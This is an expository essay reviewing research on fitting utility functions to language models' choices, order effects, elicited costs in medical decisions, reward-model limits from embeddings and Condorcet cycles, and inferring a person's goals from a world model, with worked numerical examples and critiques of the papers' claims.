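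In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models and concluded that the larger ones have coherent value systems. Much of the dispute over such claims is about what consistent answers are evidence of.

### From forced choices to utilities

The outcomes are 500 short texts. Some are about the world, such as "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and some are about the respondent, such as "You receive a kayak" or "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". The researchers show the model two outcomes as options A and B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and tell it to reply with one letter. The order of the options can affect the reply, so they ask each question in both orders, usually ten times per order, and pool the replies into one proportion.

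They then fit a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome is a random variable with a normal distribution:

U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o)).

If the utilities of x and y are independent, their difference is also normal, and the chance of choosing x is the chance that the difference is positive:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

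where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one and a separate variance for each outcome. The probability is above one half exactly when μ(x) is above μ(y), so the ordering by μ is always transitive. As with Bradley-Terry scores, the evidence for coherence is how well the fitted numbers predict the replies.

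Suppose a model chooses between a kayak and a horse, and picks the kayak 10 times out of 10 when it is option A and 4 times out of 10 when it is option B. The pooled proportion is 14/20, or 70%. Since Φ(0.52) is about 0.70, the kayak's mean must be 0.52 higher than the horse's if both variances are 0.5. If both variances were 2, the gap would have to be about 1.05. Now suppose the mean fitted from other comparisons for "You receive $10" is 0.5 below the horse's, also with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the kayak over the $10 about 85% of the time, and the researchers can check this against replies left out of the fit.

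There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so asking about every pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million replies. Mazeika and colleagues choose pairs as they go:

1. Start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, collect the replies and fit the utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked about, find those whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far.
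3. Ask about a random batch of these, relaxing the two cutoffs or adding random pairs if there are too few.
4. Refit and repeat.

This way of choosing pairs predicted the model's choices better than random selection did with the same number of questions. A question with an obvious answer, such as whether the model would prefer $500,000 to an asteroid impact, provides little information about its preferences.

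### Coherence and scale

The researchers measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. In the first version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues give these correlations across models:

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average confidence in a choice | 0.80 |
| Frequency of cycles among three outcomes (log scale) | −0.79 |
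| Prediction error of the fitted utilities | −0.77 |
| Error on lotteries with stated odds | −0.91 |

For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Coin-flip answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so the models' preferences are substantially transitive. The confidence result in the first row is weaker evidence. Mazeika and colleagues treat confidence as a sign of completeness, but the prompt doesn't allow the reply "I can't compare these", and a model could answer confidently even when it has no settled preference.

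The lottery result matters more here, because the methods in earlier sections never had to predict choices between gambles. The researchers included lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" among the options, fitted a utility to each from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. If $100 has utility 0.8 and $0 has −0.4, the lottery should have 0.2, so a fitted value of 0.5 would be an error of 0.3. The average error fell as models became more capable. It also fell for events whose odds the model had to estimate, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, though the correlation with capability was weaker (−0.68 in the second version of the paper). These trends don't show that the errors became small, but they are some evidence that the fitted utilities are cardinal, which is more than anyone has shown for cosine similarities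 or principal components.

The utilities also predicted some behaviour outside the two-option format. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

Most of these experiments used chat models, which developers had trained further after pretraining. Larger models' utilities resembled one another more than smaller models' did, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. Developers also train their assistants towards similar standards of helpfulness and harmlessness, which could also explain the resemblance, and comparing finished chat models can't separate the two influences.

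### What the probes read

If a model's choices follow a utility function, its hidden states might contain the utilities. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues gave a model one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe to predict a mean and a variance for that outcome from the hidden state at a given layer. They fitted the probe to the same forced-choice data, so that the Thurstonian formula, applied to the probe's outputs, would reproduce the model's choices as closely as possible.

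Mazeika and colleagues did this for Llama models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to the first version of the paper, probes on smaller models stayed near chance on test comparisons. They found that as models got larger, the probe's accuracy approached that of utilities fitted to each outcome separately. Probes on later layers were also more accurate.

In a large chat model, a linear probe can use the hidden state for a single outcome to predict how the model will choose between that outcome and others. The model hasn't seen the alternative when it produces this state, which makes it less likely that it improvises a preference for each pair. The probe can also score an outcome that nobody has asked about, so the method can at least be applied to new options. With 500 outcomes and vectors of several thousand numbers, however, a linear probe can fit almost any utilities to the outcomes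 it was trained on, so a demanding test must use outcomes that appeared in none of the training comparisons.

The probes don't show that the model uses this direction when it chooses. Showing this would require an intervention, such as shifting the hidden state along the direction and checking whether the choices change. The direction could also represent something that only correlates with preference, such as how pleasant the text sounds. The failure in small models is ambiguous because their choices were less coherent, so there may have been little for a probe to find.

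This method requires preference data. The researchers first collected the language model's comparisons, then fitted w to them and found that a suitable w existed. This is reward modelling on frozen representations, with the language model supplying both the representations and the labels. A principal component, by contrast, gives a candidate value direction before anyone has compared two outcomes, and a person then only has to choose its sign.

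### Order effects

In the kayak example, the model chose the kayak every time it came first and 40% of the time when it came second. Pooling the two orders gives 70%, the same figure as for a model that chose the kayak 70% of the time in either position. Pooling may therefore make preferences look more coherent than they are, because it hides the effect of order on the model's choices.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that order effects result from indifference. A model that has no preference but must answer A or B may give the same letter whichever way the options are ordered. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. On pairs where the models had no confident preference, GPT-4o often leaned towards A, while Anthropic's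 Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices markedly better when the researchers pooled the answers from both orders.

The car example makes it hard to dismiss the choices as noise. The improvement in fit is less convincing, because a utility function can't represent a preference for whichever option comes first. Pooling the two orders would therefore improve the fit whether models use a letter to signal indifference or have a fixed bias towards one letter that decides the choice whenever their preference is weak.

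Varying the amount of money in the car example could distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, and prefers more money to less, it should take $3,500 over the car. If it answers A in both orders at $2,500, $3,000 and $3,500, then it isn't indifferent in the sense the axioms require, and its preferences are incomplete over that range. At $3,000 the pooled figure is 50% in both cases, so the Thurstonian model represents incomplete preferences as a tie.

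### Instability and the assistant character

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a broader objection in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested three assumptions behind the surveys that researchers use to decide which culture's values a language model shares. The first is that the measured values belong to the model and are not an artefact of the survey's design. The second is that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others. The third is that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a chosen culture. They conclude that survey-based methods have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks.

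Forced choices over outcomes are a kind of survey, so the objection also applies to them, although the questions differ. Mazeika and colleagues did check robustness by refitting the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rewording the request, relabelling the options, and placing the question after long logs of programming work. The utilities correlated strongly across versions.

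This partly answers the worry about design, but a high correlation over a varied list can still leave disagreement on close calls, which are mostly where an agent needs an ordering. If four outcomes have utilities −3, 0, 0.1 and 3 under one wording and −3, 0.1, 0 and 3 under another, the correlation is above 0.99 even though the middle two have swapped places.

Another interpretation is that the coherent preferences belong to the assistant character whose replies a chat model produces. A larger model may portray that character more consistently, as a better novelist keeps a character's tastes the same from chapter to chapter. On this view, coherence increases with scale because larger models are better at portraying the character, rather than because they acquire preferences of their own.

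Some of the outcomes support this reading. A language model can't paddle a kayak or live in a New York apartment, so its reply about receiving one presumably depends on imagining somebody who can. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a single opening sentence, such as "You are Joe Biden", changes the utilities. When they simulated politicians, Bernie Sanders's utilities correlated at 0.98 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and at 0.13 with Donald Trump's. One set of weights can therefore produce many orderings, and the default is the one that appears when the prompt names no character.

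A character played consistently enough seems to have practical effects. If an assistant picks the same outcomes in seven languages and in the middle of programming tasks, its developers need to know what it picks, whatever the right account of its inner life. But the character's preferences may vanish when the context calls for a different character, in which case forced choices put to the default assistant are a poor guide to how the same model will behave under another prompt.

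### Axioms tested on token probabilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a narrower domain in which they controlled every feature of the options. Each option was an investment portfolio with an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. The model picked one by producing a single letter.

For seven open-weight models, the researchers read the logits of the option letters directly. The softmax rule is mathematically the same as a choice model in which each option's utility is its logit plus random noise from a particular distribution, so one run of the network gives the utility gap between options. For five proprietary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated samples.

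They also presented each pair in both orders and removed the order effect from the logits. Let Δu be the logit of A minus the logit of B. Suppose Δu is 3 when portfolio X is option A, and 1 when X is option B. The model favours A both times, but half the difference, ½(3 − 1) = 1, is a preference for X, and the average, ½(3 + 1) = 2, is a bias towards A. Without the bias, the model would choose X 73% of the time, whereas pooling sampled replies from both orders would give 61%. So if the bias towards a letter is the same in both orders, pooling preserves the direction of the preference but understates its strength. This is harmless for a ranking but distorts cardinal utilities.

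All twelve models favoured a portfolio with higher return and lower risk over one worse on both counts, and all responded smoothly to gradual changes. Other tests gave more varied results, shown here for five of the models. The first column measures whether a model splits its choices evenly between two identical portfolios (1 means an even split, and 0 means it always picks the same letter). The last column measures whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, clearly worse one is added as an option (1 means no change).

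| Model | Identical portfolios | Transitivity | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |

A score of 0.122 in the last column means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The transitivity scores are high, but Buchanan and Foster scored only triples in which the first two comparisons implied an answer to the third, and guessing would get 50% on those. Their completeness test measures only whether the model replies with a letter from the menu, so a model could pass it and still have gaps in its preferences.

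They also counted how often position decided the choice, meaning that an open-weight model favoured the same letter in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio was plainly better, but it happened in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs with roughly equal fitted utilities. These figures support the claim that order effects are more common near ties, but fit less well with interpreting those effects as indifference. In the near-equal pairs, the preference that remained after removing the effect of position averaged 1.8 in log odds, or about 6 to 1, though a few models with large logits may account for much of that average. Asking four of the models to reason before choosing strengthened the pull towards one letter in all four.

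To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Consider a portfolio with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 15%, and another with 10% and 30%. Qwen's fitted utility is 5.2 for the first and 6.9 for the second, so it is higher for the riskier portfolio. Ministral's values are 3.0 and −1.4, which reverses the ranking.

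The wording of the question could matter as much as the model. Presenting the same menus in a compact format lowered β for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which implies near indifference to risk and would reverse the choice between those two portfolios. Gemma 4's estimates varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050 across three wordings. Llama's transitivity score was at least 0.99 in both formats, so a test for cycles within one wording would have passed it both times, even though its preferences were very different.

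### Eliciting beliefs before fitting costs

The portfolio menus state the odds. In most real decisions the agent has to form its own view of how likely each outcome is, and choices alone can't then identify its preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied this problem in medical diagnosis. A model reads a patient's details and either diagnoses the disease, rules it out or defers the decision. If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

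- diagnose: (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive
- rule out: p × the cost of a false negative
- defer: a fixed cost.

Suppose a model diagnoses the disease when it could have ruled it out. If it believes the probability of disease is 20%, it must be treating a false negative as at least 4 times as bad as a false positive. If it believes the probability is 10%, it must be treating a false negative as at least 9 times as bad. The researchers therefore ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, then find the penalties that make the decisions most probable, using the logistic formula extended to three options. Only the ratios between penalties are meaningful. Adding noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the median ratios by at most 2.5%.

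This method was applied to heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The table shows how often each model chose the decision with the lowest expected cost, given the probability it had stated. The first column uses the costs the model reported when asked, and the others use costs fitted to its decisions.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's stated probability in the prompt |
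|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. Even so, agreement as low as 24% means that a developer can't learn a model's trade-offs by asking it to describe them. High scores are also hard to interpret in some settings, where the models almost always deferred, because a very low cost of deferral explains that policy perfectly without showing how the model weighs the two kinds of error.

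Yamin and colleagues found that putting a probability in the prompt changed a model's implied costs as well as its beliefs, although it should affect only the beliefs. Deferral became more costly relative to mistakes. When they gave models the correct probability, predictions that held the costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reduction in losses, compared with 0.75 for predictions that used the new costs. A utility function can therefore describe a model's decisions well under each prompt, but the function changes from prompt to prompt.

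### The model's utility and the user's

Someone who delegates a decision to an agent needs it to follow her own preference ordering. A utility function fitted to the model's choices can be coherent and still be wrong for her. For example, if an investor would take the riskier portfolio, a model that picks safer ones chooses wrongly for her, even if its choices are perfectly transitive.

The model has some preferences that few users would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve U(N) = a·ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then looked for numbers of lives with equal utility. Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest gap in utility becomes a large ratio of lives. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a constant utility gap of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one. The exact rate therefore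 deserves less weight than its direction, but an agent that maximised these utilities would act on the exact rate.

Yamin and colleagues tried telling the model what a user wants by stating the penalty for each error in the prompt. The penalties implied by the model's choices usually moved towards the target, but they moved away from it in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Buchanan and Foster had more success with fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0001 and, separately, 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on menus outside the training data. The same pretrained network can therefore support either ordering, and somebody has to choose between them. An investor would first need to find out her own β, so the elicitation problem remains.

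Mazeika and colleagues tried to give a model the preferences of a whole population. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B answered as six people with profiles drawn from US census data and a randomly assigned political party. Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on test questions. These figures measure agreement with Llama 3.3 70B's simulated votes, not with the votes of real Americans.

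## How an embedding limits the reward built on it

A developer who has as many human comparisons as she wants can rule out missing preference data as a cause of errors. Any remaining errors must come from the embedding or from giving each outcome a single score.

In the standard design described earlier, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is r(x,y) = g(φ(x,y)), where φ(x,y) is the language model's final vector and g maps it to one number. Two responses with the same vector get the same reward, whatever g is.

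In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split the error of any such reward into two parts. One comes from distinctions that φ discards. The other arises when the comparisons aren't rationalizable, meaning no single utility function reproduces them. They argue that a richer embedding shrinks the first part and enlarges the second, so a medium-sized embedding can be best. The split is exact, but the conclusion about size is more doubtful.

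### Cycles in pooled preferences

Comparisons pooled from several people may not fit any single consistent ranking, even if each person is coherent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example. A third of the population ranks three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third in the order 2, 3, 1, and the rest in the order 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

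Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward can match the majority on every pair exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They randomly drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of draws gave a cycle.

With many responses, at least one cycle is almost certain. If three people rank responses at random, any three responses form a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. Three hundred responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of avoiding cycles falls exponentially with the number of responses. They extend the result, within limits, to a model in which some responses are more popular than others.

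This theorem concerns adding more responses, but Dong and colleagues cite it as if cycles became certain with more annotators. In the second model, each response has a popularity weight λ. As the number of annotators grows, the win rate of response i over response j approaches λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula, so cycles eventually disappear for a fixed set of responses with unequal weights.

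Cycles can be rare even when at least one is almost certain to exist. In the random example, about 94% of triples contain no cycle. Real annotators also agree more than random ones do. For example, most people prefer a recipe to an insult.

### Splitting the loss

Let p̄ be the pooled win rate of y over y′, which is the chance of choosing y averaged over annotators. The reward predicts this rate as F(Δr), where F is the logistic function and Δr = r(x,y) − r(x,y′). The developer minimises the cross-entropy loss L(r), the average of −p̄ log F(Δr) − (1 − p̄) log(1 − F(Δr)) over pairs of responses. Because people disagree, even perfect predictions leave some loss, L*. The excess loss L(r) − L* is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win rates, where

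KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is zero only if p = q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs of responses that have the same two vectors as y and y′. This is the win rate that remains after φ merges responses. The decomposition is

L(r) − L* = E[KL(p̄‖p̃)] + E[KL(p̃‖F(Δr))],

where E is the average over prompts and pairs. The first term is the embedding loss and the second is the agreement cost. The split is exact because the reward makes the same prediction for every pair with the same vectors, so only the average win rate of those pairs enters the second term.

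In the Condorcet example, suppose φ gives responses 1 and 3 the same vector. Response 2 has a win rate of 1/3 against response 1 and 2/3 against response 3, so its merged win rate is 1/2. Merging also makes the rate between 1 and 3 equal to 1/2. Equal rewards fit these merged rates perfectly, leaving only the embedding loss:

KL(2/3‖1/2) = (2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats per pair of distinct responses.

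Now suppose φ separates all three responses. The embedding loss is zero, but matching the win rates would require r(1) − r(2), r(2) − r(3) and r(3) − r(1) to all equal log 2. This is impossible because the three differences add up to zero. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward.

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges 1 and 3 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
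| Separates all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The finer embedding changes the source of the loss but not the total.

A reward can also fail to match people's preferences when those preferences contain no cycle. If two thirds of people prefer option 1 to option 2 and two thirds prefer option 2 to option 3, the Bradley-Terry model requires 80% to prefer option 1 to option 3. If the actual figure is 67%, a reward can still reproduce the majority's transitive ranking, but the differences between its scores can't match all three win rates.

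### The lower bound

For an embedding φ_d with d dimensions, Dong and colleagues prove that

L(r) − L* ≥ 2e_d + ½ℓ_δ²P̄_d.

The first term on the right reflects lost distinctions, since e_d is the average of (p̄ − p̃)². The second term reflects cycles. P̄_d is a weighted chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in the merged win rates, with every majority at least ½ + δ. The factor ℓ_δ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)) is the score gap that would produce a majority of ½ + δ. Each cycle is weighted by the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among its three pairs, so cycles with a very lopsided pair count for less. Dong and colleagues say the weight discounts pairs near 50%, but their formula does the reverse.

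In the three-response example with δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.037 nats for the merged embedding and 0.012 for the separating one. The true loss is 0.038 in both cases. It is lower than 0.057 because two random draws give the same response a third of the time. The bound is nearly exact for the merged embedding but too low by a factor of about three for the separating one.

If embeddings of different sizes are nested, φ_d merges any responses that φ_{d+1} merges, so each new dimension can split groups of responses but never join them. Keeping the first d coordinates of a longer vector satisfies this assumption. Under nesting, e_d never rises with d. The cycle term P̄_d is at least P̄_∞ − 3e_d/δ², where P̄_∞ depends on cycles in the unmerged win rates with majorities of at least ½ + 2δ. Because e_d never rises, this lower bound never falls as d grows.

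The theorem covers only rewards whose predicted win rates are no more lopsided than the merged ones. This condition can exclude the reward with the lowest loss, although Dong and colleagues call it mild. For example, if people split evenly between A and B, the condition forces A and B to have equal rewards, even if A does much better than B against every other response.

The loss from merging also depends on how similar people find the merged responses. If utility changes smoothly with some distance between texts and φ merges only responses within distance ε, then e_d is at most proportional to ε²ᵅ, where α measures the smoothness. With α = 1, halving ε divides this limit by four. Dong and colleagues suggest edit distance as one such measure, but it would be a poor choice for political opinions because "legal" and "illegal" differ by only two letters.

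### Whether a larger embedding can do worse

When embeddings are nested, the lowest achievable loss never rises with the dimension, because a larger embedding can reproduce any reward built on a smaller one by giving newly separated responses the same score. So if the developer finds the best reward at each size, any rise in agreement cost is at most as large as the fall in embedding loss. Dong and colleagues reason instead that an intermediate dimension can be best, because a small embedding loses too many distinctions and a large one exposes too many cycles. The two lower bounds do move in opposite directions, but the lowest achievable loss still doesn't rise with the dimension.

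An intermediate size can still be best in practice if training stops too early or if the reward fits noise in a limited sample. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports overfitting in LoRe, a method that gives each person a weighted mix of K shared reward directions. LoRe predicted 99.5% of training comparisons correctly but only 61% of new ones. With one direction it nearly matched the original reward model's 64%, and it fell behind as K increased. K is the number of reward directions rather than embedding dimensions, but the result shows how extra flexibility can reduce accuracy even when Condorcet cycles are not the cause.

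The experiments by Dong and colleagues fit both explanations. Their synthetic annotators came in several types, whose utilities combined a shared ranking, a cyclic part that differed between types, and noise. The embedding was a random binary code, of which they kept the first d digits. They also used three real datasets:

- Jester, in which people rate jokes
- Sushi, in which people rank types of sushi
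- MT-Bench, in which people judge chatbot dialogues.

For the real data, they embedded the texts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and, for Jester and Sushi, also with all-mpnet-base-v2. The second is one of the encoders that nearly always chose the reworded opposite opinion in the hard triplets described earlier.

In these experiments, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the dimension increased, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. The researchers plot the results as curves and give no values for the losses. They fitted one free score per group of merged responses, so the total shouldn't rise with dimension if the embeddings are nested and the fit is complete. Where it did rise, gradient descent may have stopped before reaching the best scores.

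They repeated the experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Here they kept the trained model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group. They did not adjust the scores to suit the new groups, so a rise in the total is less surprising.

The paper also extends the lower bound to DPO, but it uses 8e_d where the proof supports only 2e_d. The resulting bound is too large, since in the merged three-response example it would require a loss of at least 0.148 nats, about four times the actual loss.

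### Training the embedding and the reward together

Developers usually train the embedding and the reward at the same time. Dong and colleagues study a version in which the responses also change. After each round, they multiply each response's probability by exp(βr), where r is its reward, and rescale the probabilities, so high-reward responses become more common.

For a fixed embedding, the update changes e_d by the covariance between a pair's squared embedding error and the factor by which the pair's probability changes. The average error therefore rises if the embedding is worst at distinguishing high-reward responses. A similar formula gives the change in the frequency of cycles. Fitting the reward does not guarantee that either quantity falls. In a synthetic test over ten rounds, total excess loss and embedding loss both grew, while agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension.

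The researchers also prove that the process can settle only where every remaining response has the same reward, which they regard as a degenerate result. This follows almost directly from the update, which keeps shifting probability towards higher-reward responses as long as rewards differ. A system that had settled on one excellent response would also meet this condition. The update also omits the penalty that developers normally include for moving away from the original language model. The result therefore doesn't show that joint training fails on a fixed set of comparisons.

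### What the pretrained model adds

The decomposition applies to pairs drawn from the same distribution as the developer's training pairs. On unfamiliar responses, the embedding influences the reward more, because the training comparisons determine less of it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this influence by scoring single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

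One study compared ten reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. On positive questions, Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. One developer had used the same preference data to train two of the models, one from each family. The Llama version ranked variants of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version ranked variants of "Love" highest.

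The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in their word probabilities. The difference also persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Developers can therefore change a reward model's values by changing only the pretrained model it is built on.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the vectors, keeping the rest of the network fixed, to measure what the vectors contain. Using vectors from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had not been trained as a reward model, the classifiers told harmful responses from harmless ones with 80.4% accuracy. With two preference-trained models from the same family, accuracy rose to 86.5% and 90.9%. On helpfulness, the three accuracies were 66.3%, 69.8% and 71.1%. Much of the relevant information was therefore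 available before reward training, although the Instruct model had already gone through instruction training.

### One person's preferences

The cycles in P̄_∞ come from pooling different people. If only one person supplies the comparisons and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with utility u, then p̄ = F(u(y) − u(y′)). An embedding that separates all the responses allows the reward r = u, which has no excess loss. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that a reward built on an embedding can't represent one person's coherent preferences.

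A coarse embedding can create a cycle from transitive preferences. Suppose someone assigns nine hotels the utilities 1 to 9 and always chooses the better hotel, but the embedding φ records only each hotel's country. Country A's hotels have utilities 2, 4 and 9, country B's have 1, 6 and 8, and country C's have 3, 5 and 7. A random hotel from A beats one from B in 5 of 9 pairings, and B beats C, and C beats A, at the same rate. These country-level win rates form a cycle, which an embedding that distinguishes the hotels removes. Agreement cost can therefore fall as the embedding becomes richer, although its lower bound cannot.

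Low embedding loss also doesn't mean that an embedding contains information about preferences. Numbering the hotels in the order they appear in a brochure separates them perfectly and has zero embedding loss, but the numbers don't indicate which one she prefers.

Fitting a separate reward for each person avoids cycles that come from pooling people's preferences. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes using the same features φ(x,y) for everyone but separate weights for each person. Eldagla and colleagues tested a related method that adds an individual adjustment to a shared reward direction. On synthetic data with strongly conflicting preferences, a single shared direction correctly predicted 52% of new choices, compared with 91% for individual directions.

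The individual adjustments didn't help on real data. Removing them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for 200 users in the Community Alignment dataset. The method could find a strong preference that the researchers planted in embeddings from another dataset, PRISM, where accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the method could still have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently. The embeddings came from a reward model already trained on comparisons, and that training may have removed some of the differences between people.

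Individual adjustments also failed to improve accuracy for 60 new users. With five comparisons per user, they lowered it by 1.2 percentage points compared with using the shared direction for everyone, and with fifty they brought no improvement.

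## Inferring a person's goals from a learned world model

Fitting a reward to one person requires comparisons from her, and in the previous section even fifty comparisons brought no improvement for new users. Researchers could instead infer her goals from a model's predictions of her behaviour. A model that predicts the world well must also predict the people in it, including what a particular person would do in situations she has never faced. The endogenous reward was inferred in a similar way from next-token probabilities, but that method assumed that the writers of the training text were near-optimal.

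*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 post by three participants in the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, applies this idea to an agent that plans by searching over actions. Its proposal simplifies alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) protocol. Both are almost entirely theoretical, and the only implementation in the post is a toy example with very few possible policies, environments and utility functions.

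### From predictions to a utility function

A world model is a network that predicts future observations from past ones. Its latent state is the internal vector that represents the world at one moment. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The post calls the person whose preferences matter the operator, and its procedure has five steps:

1. Train a world model, judging it only by the accuracy of its predictions.
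2. Search the model for computations that act like agents, and pick out the one that represents the operator.
3. Read off the policy that the model predicts for her, as a probability distribution over policies.
4. Infer a utility function over sequences of latent states that explains this policy.
5. Once the utility function is good enough, attach a planner that searches for actions whose predicted consequences score highly.

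Because the planner maximises expected utility, its preferences are coherent even over lotteries and cover every future the world model can represent. Making sure that this ordering matches the person's own preferences is the hard part.

The fourth step needs a measure of how well a policy serves a given utility function. Kosoy's measure, which the post adopts, compares the person's policy π* with policies drawn at random from a distribution ξ:

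g(π* | U) = −log₂ Pr[E(U | π) ≥ E(U | π*)], with π drawn from ξ.

E(U | π) is the expected utility of following π across the worlds the person might be in. If one in 16 random policies does at least as well as hers, g is 4 bits. The measure depends only on what her policy achieves, not on how anyone computes that policy.

Almost any behaviour serves some utility function well if the function is contrived enough, so the post adds a simplicity prior. Let K(U) be the Kolmogorov complexity of U, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Let p be the probability inside the logarithm. Then

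P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / p = 2^(g − K(U)).

Each extra bit of description halves a candidate's weight, and each extra bit of g doubles it.

Suppose the model predicts that a woman will take the train rather than fly on each of her next four trips. All 16 possible policies are equally likely under ξ. The description lengths below are only illustrative.

| Candidate utility function | K | p | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
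| One point for every trip by train | 3 | 1/16 | 2 |
| One point if the first trip is by train | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Her policy scores higher than any other under the first function, but half of all policies score as well as hers under the second. The first function is therefore twice as probable, even though its description is longer.

The formula also addresses the reversal problem. If the candidate is "one point for every flight", her policy is the worst possible, so every random policy does at least as well and p is 1. With K = 3, the weight is only 1/8.

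A third candidate function gives one point for doing exactly what she does. Only her own policy earns the point, so p is 1/16 again. Her behaviour is so regular that describing it might also take only 3 bits, in which case the weight is 2 and this function ties with the first. An agent that wanted her to travel by train might warn her about a strike, but an agent with this third function would be no help, because it would want her to do whatever she was going to do anyway.

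Mistakes favor the copying function. Suppose she books a flight by accident for the second trip. Five of the 16 policies now do at least as well as hers by the first function, so its weight falls to 0.4. The copying function needs two more bits to specify which of the four trips is the exception, but its p is still 1/16, so its weight is 0.5, the higher of the two. With a hundred trips and one mistake, the two weights would be almost equal.

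*Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts that irrational behaviour will show up as a lower g rather than as odd exceptions in the utility function. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the result depends on ξ and on the relative weight of simplicity and intelligence, which the post suggests tuning on simple test agents.

### Splitting behaviour into planner and reward

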